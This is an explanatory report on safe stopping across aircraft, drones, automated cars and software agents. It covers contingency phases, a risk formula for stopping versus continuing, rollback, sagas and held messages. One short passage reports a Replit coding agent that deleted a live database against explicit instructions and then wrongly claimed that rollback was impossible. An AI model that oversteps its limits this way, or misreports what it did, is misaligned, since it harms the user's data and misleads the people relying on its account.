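The grades only help if the crew diagnose the fault correctly. In March 2009, a Sikorsky S-92 helicopter flying to an oil platform off Newfoundland lost oil pressure in its main gearbox. The manual called for an immediate landing, which would have meant ditching in a very cold sea. The crew expected the oil temperature to rise if the gearbox had lost its oil. They saw no rise, so they headed for shore. About ten minutes later, a gear that drove the tail rotor failed and the helicopter crashed into the water, killing 17 of the 18 people on board. Flying on can seem cautious when the only alternative is ditching, which may be why the manual's instruction has to be so direct.

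### Normal, contingency and emergency phases for drones

Drone operators in Europe and elsewhere use a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), which an international group of regulators developed. It divides an operation into three phases according to how much control is left.

In the normal phase, the drone follows its plan within a defined block of airspace. If something abnormal happens, such as a gust pushing the drone outside that block, the operation enters the contingency phase. It is still under control, and a prepared procedure brings the drone back or lands it at a planned site. A margin of airspace around the block, called the contingency volume, leaves room for this. If the procedure fails or the drone leaves the contingency volume, the operation is out of control and the emergency phase begins. The operator then tries to limit the harm, for example by cutting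 the motors before the drone can reach a crowd.

The ground risk buffer is the strip of ground beyond the contingency volume where a falling drone should come down. A simple rule in SORA makes the buffer at least as wide as the drone's height. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses all power at 100 metres, it falls for 4.5 seconds and lands about 90 metres further on, ignoring air resistance, so a 100-metre buffer is wide enough. From a height of 30 metres, the same drone would travel 49 metres and land outside a 30-metre buffer. Air resistance shortens both distances, but a fast, low drone may still need more room than the simple rule provides.

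Adolf, Ortlieb and colleagues (2020), in *voloCHRIS Final Project Report*, similarly distinguish contingencies from emergencies for an autonomous air taxi. A contingency is a "Plan B" that the aircraft follows while the situation is still under control, whereas an emergency is a situation that is no longer under control. For each contingency, they specify how the aircraft detects it and how the aircraft responds. Examples include a change of landing site, a lost radio link, an overheating motor and a battery that has reached its lower limit.

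Several well-known safety features fit into this sequence. A lost-link routine belongs to the contingency phase and may make the drone climb or return to the last point where it had a signal. A parachute belongs to the emergency phase because using one means giving up control over where the aircraft lands. If the pilot becomes incapacitated, emergency autoland chooses an airport and lands the aircraft there without human help.

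Air traffic controllers need to know what an aircraft will do when its automatic emergency system takes over, but no international standard covers these systems. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), from the controllers' federation IFATCA, describes how they differ. If the cabin loses pressure and nobody responds, some Dassault jets turn 90 degrees to the left as they descend, while an Airbus A350 following its flight plan moves about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) to the right of its route. Either response may be reasonable, but a controller who does not know which to expect may struggle to keep other aircraft clear.

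### Plan, decide and execute

If no pilot is on board, software may have to choose where to land. NASA divides this work into planning a set of contingencies before or during the flight, deciding which one fits the situation, and executing it. In *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management*, Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024) tested ways of doing this for simulated air taxis over New York. The software was given the available landing sites at the start. Its only options at each step were to let the aircraft continue, divert it to another site or send it back to its departure point.

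One version followed fixed rules. It diverted the aircraft if the battery had too little energy left to complete the flight, or if there was a hazard along the route or at the destination. It first looked for a safe path through the existing network of flight corridors. If there was none, it flew straight to the closest site it could reach without crossing a hazardous area, or took the path with the lowest total risk.

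Alvarez and colleagues compared this version with software that learned from simulated flights in which the battery's charge, the wind and the condition of the navigation system could vary. Learned software may cope better with combinations of problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but engineers can work out what an aircraft will do much more easily from six rules than from a trained network. With either approach, an aircraft in the simulation could still run out of energy before it reached a landing site, and the software then estimated the chance that it would kill somebody on the ground.

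### Is continuing the mission worth the risk?

Many drones already have a fixed response to each foreseeable fault, such as flying home when the radio link fails. Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026), in *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, argue that such fixed responses are too limited for large cargo drones. They derived requirements from deliveries to offshore wind farms, cargo flights between regional airports and humanitarian aid missions. In all three, the system has to respond to changes around the drone, faults in the drone and the loss of a mission goal, for example when people are standing in the drop zone.

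A drone can respond to a failure tactically, by dealing with the immediate problem, or strategically, by changing the goals of the mission. If an engine loses power, the tactical response may be to reconfigure itself at once. The drone then has to make a strategic decision about whether to skip a delivery, change the order of its stops or go home. Current systems mostly handle the tactical part and leave the strategic part to a remote operator, who may have a poor connection or several other drones to look after.

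Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the software should rank plans partly by how many landing sites remain within reach. If two plans would both complete every delivery, the one with an extra site should rank higher. The drone's route would therefore account for possible landings while everything was still working, much as an airline's ETOPS route does. The number of sites is only a rough measure, because three small fields in the path of the same storm may be less useful than one good runway.

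The best last resort also depends on the mission. A plan for wind farm deliveries lets a drone deliberately crash into the sea if it cannot return home, to protect workers and turbines. Nagarajan and colleagues reject deliberate crashes for humanitarian flights, because there may be no known safe place to crash and the drone may be needed for more deliveries. Their requirements are sensible, but they come from an analysis of partly fictitious missions, and the team has not yet built and flown the integrated system it proposes.

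### A landing plan in 2.9 seconds

If an engine fails, the software may have only seconds to find a landing path. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) presents a planner for this and tests it in simulation. Atkins had earlier worked on the case of Flight 1549.

The new planner is also designed to keep the gliding aircraft away from other traffic. Tekaslan and Atkins divided the airspace around Washington, D.C., into 9,000 cells and estimated how busy each one was from flights recorded on 29 January 2025, the day an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. Only 9.3% of the cells contained any recorded airport traffic. Such recordings can miss helicopters and small aircraft, so Tekaslan and Atkins added helicopter routes and no-fly zones from aviation charts.

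The planner then searches for a path that the aircraft can fly without power. It builds the path step by step, favouring steps that bring the aircraft towards the runway at the right height and heading. It also penalises time spent in busy airspace and, if the user includes ground risk, flight over densely populated areas. The test aircraft was a Cessna 182, a small single-engine aeroplane. The planner sets the target speed midway between the speed that gives the longest glide and the highest speed at which the flaps can safely be out. This reduces the aircraft's range somewhat but leaves a larger margin against stalling.

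The planner took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop when it considered only airspace risk. In that time, an aeroplane gliding at 40 metres per second with a glide ratio of 10 to 1 would travel 116 metres and lose about 12 metres of height. The planner is therefore fast enough to be useful even in a case like Flight 1549, although the average does not show how long the slowest searches take.

Tekaslan and Atkins assume, however, that at least one landing site is within reach and that the wind is steady and known. The software also has to detect the engine failure before it can start planning. The traffic map is fixed, so it shows where aircraft usually fly rather than where they are at that moment. Controllers still have to move aircraft out of the way, though the planner can reduce how many.

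### The airspace closure of 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, after hijackers had flown two airliners into the World Trade Center, the FAA had to halt almost all civil flying in the United States. It stopped departures nationwide at about 9:25 a.m. Aircraft at the gate or on a taxiway could comply by staying where they were, as cars can.

At about 9:45 the FAA ordered the roughly 4,500 aircraft already in the air to land at the nearest suitable airport. Each needed a runway, enough fuel to reach it and a controller to keep other aircraft out of its way. The skies were clear of civil traffic by about 12:15, which means an average of 30 aircraft landed every minute for two and a half hours.

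Many flights from Europe were already over the Atlantic. Some had enough fuel to turn back, but others were too far across. About 240 aircraft landed in Canada instead, including 38 airliners in Gander, a Newfoundland town of about 10,000 people. Gander's airport was large enough because transatlantic flights had once needed to refuel there.

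## How can stopping now be weighed against going on to a better place?

A car with a fault can often either stop in its lane or drive on to an exit. Similarly, a pilot with a failing aircraft may have to choose between a nearby field and a distant runway. The nearer place is usually worse, but reaching the better one means travelling longer with the fault. A short formula can show when the extra time is worth it.

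### One formula for both vehicles

If the risks are small, the total risk of a plan is roughly

*R = h·t + p + w·T*

where

- *h* is the risk per hour of going on with the fault,
- *t* is the time it takes to reach the end state,
- *p* is the risk of the final manoeuvre, such as pulling over or touching down,
- *w* is the risk per hour of waiting in the end state, and
- *T* is the time until help arrives.

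*R* is then the approximate probability that the plan leads to a serious accident. The formula is an illustration, and the numbers below are round figures chosen to show how its terms interact, not measured accident rates.

Adding the terms is accurate only when they are small. If *h* is 0.001 per hour, going on for 40 minutes adds a risk of about 0.0007, and an exact calculation gives almost the same result. If *h* is 1 per hour, multiplying by the same 40 minutes gives 67%, but the true figure is 49%, because multiplying also counts accidents after the first, which would have ended the trip.

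### The car: lane or exit?

Take a car whose fault would cause one serious accident in 1,000 hours of driving, so *h* is 0.001. It can stop in its lane within seconds, which makes *h·t* negligible. The manoeuvre has a risk of 0.00001, and waiting in the lane has a risk of 0.002 per hour. If help takes half an hour, the total is

0.00001 + 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.00101

Nearly all of this comes from the wait. The car could instead drive for two minutes to an exit, where the manoeuvre is equally risky and the risk of waiting is negligible:

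0.001 × 2/60 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.00004

Stopping in the lane is therefore more than 20 times as risky as driving to the exit. Stopping is better only if two minutes of driving add more than 0.001 to the risk, which requires *h* to exceed about 0.03 per hour, or one serious accident every 33 hours. A car that can no longer detect what is ahead might well exceed that rate.

Whether the car should stop at once depends on the road. If the exit is ten minutes away, the threshold drops to 0.006 per hour. On a quiet street where waiting is 100 times safer than in the motorway lane, waiting half an hour adds only 0.00001 to the risk, so the car should stop at once even if *h* is 0.001.

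### The aircraft: field or airport?

An aircraft that has landed safely has almost no further risk from waiting, so *w·T* drops out and the landing itself matters more. With *h* again at 0.001, an airport 40 minutes away with a landing risk of 0.000001 gives

0.001 × 40/60 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0007

A field five minutes away, where the landing has a risk of 0.01, gives

0.001 × 5/60 + 0.01 ≈ 0.0101

The field is about 15 times as risky. It becomes the better choice only when *h* exceeds about 0.017 per hour, because the extra 35 minutes in the air are then more dangerous than the rough landing. The graded instructions in flight manuals, from "land immediately" to "land as soon as practicable", reflect a similar comparison made in advance, so the pilot does not have to estimate *h*.

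In both cases, the threshold is the extra risk at the nearer place divided by the extra time needed to reach the better one.

| Choice | Extra risk at the nearer place | Extra time to the better place | Nearer place wins if *h* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane or exit | 0.001 | 2 minutes | 0.03 per hour |
| Field or airport | 0.01 | 35 minutes | 0.017 per hour |

The two thresholds are close only because of the numbers chosen, but the risks differ in timing whatever numbers are used. The danger of stopping in the lane builds up while the car waits, so a fast recovery crew can reduce it. The danger of landing in the field is over within seconds of touchdown, so rescuers can do little beyond treating the injured.

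### What if *h* is wrong?

The calculations treat *h* as a known constant, but a pilot or an automated system rarely knows it well. Suppose the crew think their fault is probably minor, with *h* at 0.001, but see a 10% chance that it is serious, with *h* at 0.3. The average is about 0.03, which is above the threshold of 0.017, so they should choose the field. A chance of just over 5% would be enough. Using the most likely value of *h* instead of the average can give the wrong answer.

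The risk may also grow with time, as when a gearbox is losing oil. If *h* starts at 0.001 and doubles every ten minutes, the total risk of flying to the airport is about 0.004, and the airport is still the better choice. If *h* doubles every five minutes, the total is about 0.031, three times the risk of landing in the field. The starting risk is the same in both cases, so the crew need to know how fast the fault is getting worse as well as how bad it is now.

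A fault may also cause the system to misjudge *h*. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco treated its collision as a side impact, so any estimate of *h* based on that mistake would have been far too low, however careful the arithmetic. Engineers can reduce this problem by setting some responses in advance. For example, the wait that Koopman recommends after any collision has the same effect as assuming a high *h* until somebody has checked the scene. With *h* set above 0.03, the car in the motorway example would stay in its lane.

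Two other simplifications bias the result in opposite directions. The formula counts every serious accident equally, although a crash from cruising height is usually far worse than a rough landing in a field. If accidents on the way are ten times as harmful, the aircraft's threshold falls to about 0.0017 per hour, not far above the assumed 0.001. The formula also treats each plan as final. A landing in a field can't be undone, but a crew heading for the airport can still pick another field if the fault gets worse, provided there are fields along the route. That flexibility is a reason to go on a little longer than the formula suggests.

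### The fault can make the manoeuvre riskier

The risk of the final manoeuvre, *p*, also depends on what has failed. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), from Keio University, examines a motorway car with one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. It identifies what information the car loses when different sensors fail and sorts the resulting hazards into three types. Some failures make it dangerous to change lanes, perhaps on one side only. Others also make it dangerous to keep to the lane, for instance when the car can no longer detect the lane markings. The third type of hazard affects braking and speed.

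The Keio researchers' remedy is for the software to add virtual objects representing hazards that the failed sensors might miss. The car then chooses its manoeuvre based on the time to a possible collision and the time gap to other vehicles. In simulations of three motorway scenarios, this reduced the risk of a collision while the car made its way to a stop. The hazard analysis was qualitative, so it gives no value for *p*.

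The formula can at least show how much a sensor failure would have to raise the risk of going on before stopping now became the better choice. In the car example, the risk of pulling over at the exit would have to rise about a hundredfold, to nearly 0.001, before it was better to stop in the lane. The risk could plausibly get that high if the car had to cross two lanes without seeing what was beside it.

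Stopping in the lane can also be dangerous. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation that several of them ran, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback can be considered unsafe. The lane stop in the example has a low *p* only if the traffic behind has enough room and time to react.

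### When it is already too late

The formula compares places the vehicle can still reach. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, can be used to work out which places those are. It starts with a *failure set* of all the states the system must never enter, such as a collision with a wall. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines the *viability kernel*, the largest possible safe set, as the set of states from which the system can avoid failure for all time. A system inside the kernel always has at least one action that keeps it there. Once outside, it will reach failure in a finite time, whatever the controller does.

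A system can leave the kernel before anything has visibly gone wrong. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) shows this with a toy model of a spaceship. In states 1, 2 and 3, the spaceship has an action that keeps it from ever failing. In state 4 it has not failed yet, but no action can prevent failure. Vehicle researchers call such states *inevitable collision states*.

The standard example is a car heading for a wall with no room to steer around it, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) works through. If the car can brake at a rate *a* and the wall is a distance *d* away, its highest safe speed is

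*v = √(2ad)*

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres from a speed of up to 28 metres per second, or 102 km/h. At 110 km/h it needs 58 metres to stop, so it will hit a wall 50 metres away even though the road up to the wall is clear.

A fault can push a vehicle out of the kernel without changing its position or speed. At 90 km/h and 50 metres from the wall, the same car needs 39 metres to stop and is safe. If a fault then halves its braking, it needs 78 metres and can no longer avoid a collision. A car that may lose half its braking should therefore slow to 72 km/h before it comes within 50 metres of the wall.

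These limits depend on an accurate model of the vehicle. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) notes that several definitions of safety in this field rely on the same assumption. If the road is icier than modeled, a state the software classes as safe may already be an inevitable collision state.

Engineers can prepare for a lost sensor in a similar way. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (2020) calculates where a vehicle must be, relative to another, to guarantee that it can avoid a collision for a set time even if it loses track of the other vehicle at any moment. In an example with a limit of five seconds, the vehicle starts within the area the other could reach in that time but can still manoeuvre to avoid a collision. To keep this guarantee, a vehicle has to stay in such positions while its sensors are still working, because they could fail without warning.

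### Staying safe without control

A parked car stays in its safe set without any control. An aircraft in flight can also be in the viability kernel if it can still reach somewhere to land, but it must keep acting to remain in the kernel. If landing did not count as a permitted outcome, the kernel of an aircraft with limited fuel would be empty.

An aeroplane that has lost its engines can leave the kernel within minutes if the pilot delays. From a height of 3,000 metres, with a glide ratio of 10 to 1, it can reach a runway 25 kilometres away with 500 metres of height to spare. If it glides at 40 metres per second, it loses about 4 metres of height each second, so the pilot can circle for about two minutes at most before the runway is out of reach. After that, if there is nowhere else to land, the aeroplane is outside the kernel, even though it is still gliding under full control.

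The parked car is safe if failure means only driving into something, but if failure includes being hit, its safety also depends on other drivers. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robust version of the safe set, in which the system must remain safe against every disturbance the analysis allows for. If the analysis allows for an inattentive lorry driver, a car in a live lane is outside this set, and so is a car on the hard shoulder. The formula needs *w* because this test cannot distinguish between the two places, although they differ greatly in risk.

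The software or the crew should first use viability to rule out any place that is out of reach, then use the formula to compare the risks of those that remain. The airport's risk of 0.0007 in the example assumes that the fuel lasts for 40 minutes, so the formula's answer is meaningless if it lasts for only 30. Brettin and colleagues apply a similar idea to remotely operated cars. They would let a car operate only where a dedicated system could bring it to an adequate MRC, so that it would always have a planned way to stop if it lost its connection.

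### When is an MRC acceptable?

The formula can identify the better of two plans, but that plan may still be too risky. Kröger and Brettin cite a broader test from Magnus Gyllenhammar and colleagues' *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2021). It combines the frequency of the manoeuvre, the risk of the position and the speed of resolution.

The risk of the position corresponds to *w*, and the speed of resolution determines *T*. The formula leaves out frequency because *R* is the risk of a single event, so the risk for a whole fleet is *R* multiplied by the number of manoeuvres per hour of driving. If each car stops in its lane once in 1,000 hours, at a risk of 0.00101 each time, the fleet has about one serious accident per million hours from this cause. If each car stops once in ten hours, it has about one per 10,000 hours. A stopping place that is acceptable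 for a rare fault may therefore be unacceptable for a common one.

A more cautious system can therefore be more dangerous overall. If engineers make the software stop at weaker signs of trouble, each fault may be less likely to cause harm, but the car will stop more often. A change that halves the risk per event but triples the number of events raises the total risk by half.

The three criteria become harder to meet when many cars stop together, as they did in Wuhan. If 100 cars stop in live lanes at once and recovery crews can clear one every three minutes, the average wait is about two and a half hours. At a risk of 0.002 per hour, each car's average waiting risk is 0.005, five times that of a single car that waits half an hour. An assessment based on isolated breakdowns would underestimate this risk. The risk can also change while a car waits. Kröger and Brettin warn that even a stop on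 the shoulder may not stay safe as the traffic changes, and they want somebody to end the stop as quickly as possible.

According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), the regulation that implements Germany's rules on automated driving requires the "immediate" removal of a vehicle whose risk-minimal state endangers traffic or obstructs its flow. The review objects that every risk-minimal state has some residual risk, so the rule, taken literally, would demand the complete absence of risk and technically prohibit automated vehicles.

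A more workable rule would compare the risk of moving the car with the risk of leaving it for the rest of the wait. If the car has another half hour to wait in the motorway lane, a two-minute drive to a safe place is worthwhile when *h* is below about 0.03 per hour. If help is five minutes away, *h* has to be below about 0.005 per hour. So a car that should have moved right after it stopped may be safer staying where it is once the recovery crew is close.

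## What is left behind when a software agent stops?

When a software agent stops, the risk depends on the condition of the files, accounts and other systems it was changing. When a car stops, the risk depends mainly on its position, which a software agent doesn't have.

### How an agent acts

A language model can only write text. To let it act, a developer puts it inside a program, the harness, which carries out the actions that the model's text requests. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes the loop:

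1. The harness sends the model a request containing the task and the conversation so far.
2. The model replies. The reply may contain a tool call, such as a request to change a customer's address.
3. The harness decides whether to allow the call and, if so, runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends it to the model, which replies with the next step.

The loop ends when the model finishes the task, the agent reaches a limit on steps or spending, or a person presses Stop. After a halt, the harness should make no new tool calls or model requests, but the effects of earlier calls remain.

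A tool that is already running may continue after it is interrupted. In three attempts, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in Crewroom, a harness Joshi had built. Each time, the harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end. Anyone who trusted the message would have been wrong about what the agent had done. The test covered only one mode of one harness, so it does not show how common the fault is.

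Joshi recommends that a harness log each call with lasting effects before the tool starts, and log each result before the user sees it. If the harness then crashes, a call logged without a result may or may not have taken effect. The harness can mark it "outcome unknown, check before repeating", which is more useful than marking it as failed.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has in its context from what it has changed in the world. A harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly reverse changes to the world, and how much it can reverse depends on the actions that made them.

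### Four things a halt can leave

Tasks differ in what remains if the agent stops halfway.

| What a halt leaves | Examples | What somebody still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reading files, drafting a letter | Nothing, or start again later |
| A half-finished change | Moving a database, paying a list of suppliers | Complete it or reverse it |
| A continuing obligation | An open market position, a heating system under the agent's control | Take over or wind it down |
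| Something already released | A sent email, a published document | Correct it or warn the recipients |

An agent that only reads can stop as safely as a car in a car park, but one that controls a greenhouse's heating is more like an aircraft in flight. If it stops while the heating valve is open, the temperature keeps rising until somebody closes the valve.

A single task can pass through several of these conditions. An agent paying suppliers leaves nothing behind if it stops while reading the invoices, but it leaves a half-finished change if it stops after the third payment. The right response to a fault can therefore change during a run, as it does for a pilot once the aircraft passes V1.

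Developers can label tools in advance, but the labels are rough. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from R0, for calls that only read, to R4, which includes messages to outsiders and any call that the paper's rules do not recognise. In its draft register of 536 tools, 62% are in R0 and 21% in R4. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the register and 67 were higher. The label may also depend on the details of a call. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can trigger a function that changes data.

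### 6,000 of 10,000 accounts

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts from an old billing system to a new one at 100 accounts a minute. There are four regions of 2,500 accounts each, and the agent moves one region at a time because the company bills a whole region at once. After an hour it has moved 6,000 accounts, which is two complete regions and 1,000 accounts of the third. Then a check fails because the balances in the new system no longer add up to the total in the old one.

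The agent could halt, roll back or finish the current region. Each option works only if people prepared for it before the migration began.

| Option | Result | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 6,000 accounts in the new system and 4,000 in the old, with one region split | A record of which system holds each account, and a way to run both systems side by side |
| Roll back | All 10,000 accounts in the old system | A copy of each account from before the move, a log of later changes, and an old system that still works |
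| Finish the region | 7,500 accounts in the new system and 2,500 in the old, with no region split | Batches that each end in a consistent state, and a test of whether the fault affects the remaining accounts |

Halting prevents the agent from damaging more accounts, but it may cause billing errors. If the company bills the third region that night from the new system alone, 1,500 customers will receive no bill. If it bills from both systems without a record of who has moved, 1,000 customers may receive two bills.

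Rolling back takes another hour if the agent moves accounts back at the same speed. Meanwhile, customers have been using the new system. If 2% of those already moved have made a payment or changed an address, restoring the old copies will erase changes made by 120 people.

Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this problem with text files. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the colleague's work. Comparing and merging the versions preserved the colleague's edits if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, but left the conflict unresolved if both had changed the same passage. A company that wants to roll back a migration needs a similar way to merge changes, and someone to settle the conflicts.

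Finishing the region takes 15 minutes and moves another 1,500 accounts. If the fault damages one account in 200, about 30 are already wrong and finishing will add seven or eight. That may be acceptable to avoid leaving the region split. But if the fault began 100 accounts ago and has damaged every account since, finishing will increase the damaged accounts from 100 to 1,600.

The failed check alone does not show which of these two cases applies, so the agent should usually pause first while somebody compares a sample of accounts, unless a billing run is about to start. A short pause keeps the other two options open, but a long one makes rolling back harder because customers keep making changes. As with the car choosing between a lane and an exit, the best choice depends on the risk of going on and the harm waiting would do.

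### Transactions and sagas

The oldest protection against half-finished changes is the atomic transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. When a bank moves £100 between two accounts, the database has to subtract it from one and add it to the other. It makes both changes permanent in a single step, called the commit. If the computer fails before the commit, the database discards both.

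In the migration, moving each account in its own transaction could ensure that none ends up half moved, if both systems support it. But a single transaction for all 10,000 accounts could lock customers out for 100 minutes.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed a solution to this problem for databases. They split a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, called a saga, and let other work run in between. Each step that may need reversing has a compensating transaction, *C*₁ for *T*₁ and *C*₂ for *T*₂. If the saga fails after the third step, the system runs *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁ in that order. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or the compensating transactions amend what was done.

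A saga offers less protection than an atomic transaction. Other users can see the result of each step before the saga finishes, and may act on it. Compensation also offsets an effect without erasing it. If an agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one payment, the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee.

Some compensating actions are available only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025) notes that some services may let a user undo an action within a time limit, and others may undo the action but not return the payment. It proposes that each service report its limits along with its result, so that a program can calculate the earliest deadline. If an agent books a hotel with free cancellation for 24 hours and a car with free cancellation for one hour, the agent can cancel the whole trip without charge for only one hour.

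### What a checkpoint can restore

A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to later. An agent's checkpoint should include both the conversation and the environment. If the harness restores only the files, the model's context will still describe changes that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the two together and lets the agent resume with information from its earlier attempts. The paper reports higher success rates on long tasks than with the alternatives tested.

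STRATUS, an agent system described in *POLAR* (2026), makes changes in limited batches and keeps a stack of its actions. It measures how severe the problem is and, based on the result, either accepts a batch or has a separate undo agent reverse it. The system can therefore decide whether to roll back without anyone first diagnosing the fault.

But a checkpoint covers only what the harness controls. *Cordon* (2026) limits true rollback to local data that it can recover. It holds back effects on the outside world until the whole transaction has passed its checks. Once released, those effects can only be compensated for or recorded for later review.

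Even local recovery can be incomplete. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with the database program SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had just created left behind an empty internal table, which is probably harmless. Deleting the table after someone else had added a row was worse, because it destroyed that row and left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted.

Most agent research does not address rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing effects outside the agent were even rarer.

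### Why a sent message cannot be rolled back

The recipient of an email has their own copy. The sender can delete the original or send a correction, but neither makes the recipient forget what the email said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore count a change as exactly restorable only if no outsider has seen it or acted on it, no matter how good the backup is.

A sent email cannot be recalled, so the only reliable protection is to delay sending it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the agent can cancel the car, and the hotel for a fee, but it cannot undo the email. The paper's system makes the bookings immediately but holds the email until the whole group of actions is ready to become final.

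Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on tasks that the system should have abandoned, for reasons such as a failed tool, a timeout or outdated information. They compared it with other methods in 500 trials each.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Holding the message until commit | 0 |

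In a separate set of 500 trials where the message should have gone out, every method sent it every time, so the delay did not block legitimate messages. But the protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the message, the system wrongly sent it in 300 of 500 trials.

Delaying a group of messages also cannot guarantee that either all of them are sent or none are. If an agent has to email two companies and the second email fails after the first has gone out, the agent can only report what happened.

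### When the confirmation goes missing

Stopping is especially awkward just after an agent has asked another system to do something. Suppose a payment service charges a customer's card, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent receives an error. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice, but if it stops, its records won't show whether the customer has paid.

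*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 12 simulated business tasks, including payments and database changes. It ran each trial twice with the same settings, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The comparison separated agents that could not do the task from those that could do it but could not recover.

In 2,880 pairs with two small open models, the agents completed 84% of the normal runs. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated an effect in 53% of trials. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of the normal runs, but when they retried, they recovered in only 21% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

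The timing of the fault strongly affected whether the agent recovered. Sah and colleagues compared three fault timings on four of the tasks, using the commercial models. The table gives the share of otherwise successful trials in which the agent recovered.

| Method | Before the change | During the change | After the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Label each request so that the service can ignore repeats | 77% | 0% | 46% |
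| Check the current state, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Trying again is safe if the change has not started. If it has finished, the agent can find that out by checking before it tries again. The middle column corresponds to the half-finished migration, and no method did well there. The 26% comes entirely from one task, a cloud deployment, in which the agent always recovered. In the other three tasks, the agent could not see the partial change or had no suitable way to repair it. In one of those, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt.

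Labels do little if the service ignores them, and only three of the 12 tasks used services that recognised them. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise repeated requests, recovery from a lost confirmation rose to 97%, with no duplicates. The best remedy was therefore to change the services rather than improve the model. But all this evidence comes from 12 simulated tasks with one fault at a time, and the researchers added the check-first method after the main experiment.

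### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a program far simpler than a modern AI agent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how the loss happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, the firm installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, so orders carrying the flag switched the old function back on at that server.

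Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that kept count and did not retest the rest. As a result, on 1 August the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, restoring the earlier software. This made matters worse because the earlier software had not been written for the orders now arriving. Those orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg on the seven servers too.

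If the loss had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, disconnecting the router after five would have limited it to about $51 million. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

But disconnecting could not undo the trades already made. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. If the first group had fallen by 1% and the second had risen by 1%, Knight would have lost another $66.5 million without placing another order. Somebody had to decide how quickly to close the positions, and trading such large amounts could itself move prices.

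The firm later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, as the SEC (2013) announced that October.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, although he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Stopping the agent could not restore the records. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. A backup is therefore of limited use if people rely on the agent that caused the damage to tell them whether it works.

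### Is doing nothing passive?

Assuming that an agent can avoid harm by doing nothing also causes problems in theoretical work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that suddenly ceasing to act may be "anything but passive", for example if the agent is carrying a heavy box.

They were discussing how to train an agent to avoid side effects. One approach subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

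*penalty = β · d(s, b)*

Here *s* is the state the agent's actions produce, *b* is a baseline state, *d* measures the difference between them, and *β* sets how much that difference counts. The difficulty is choosing *b*.

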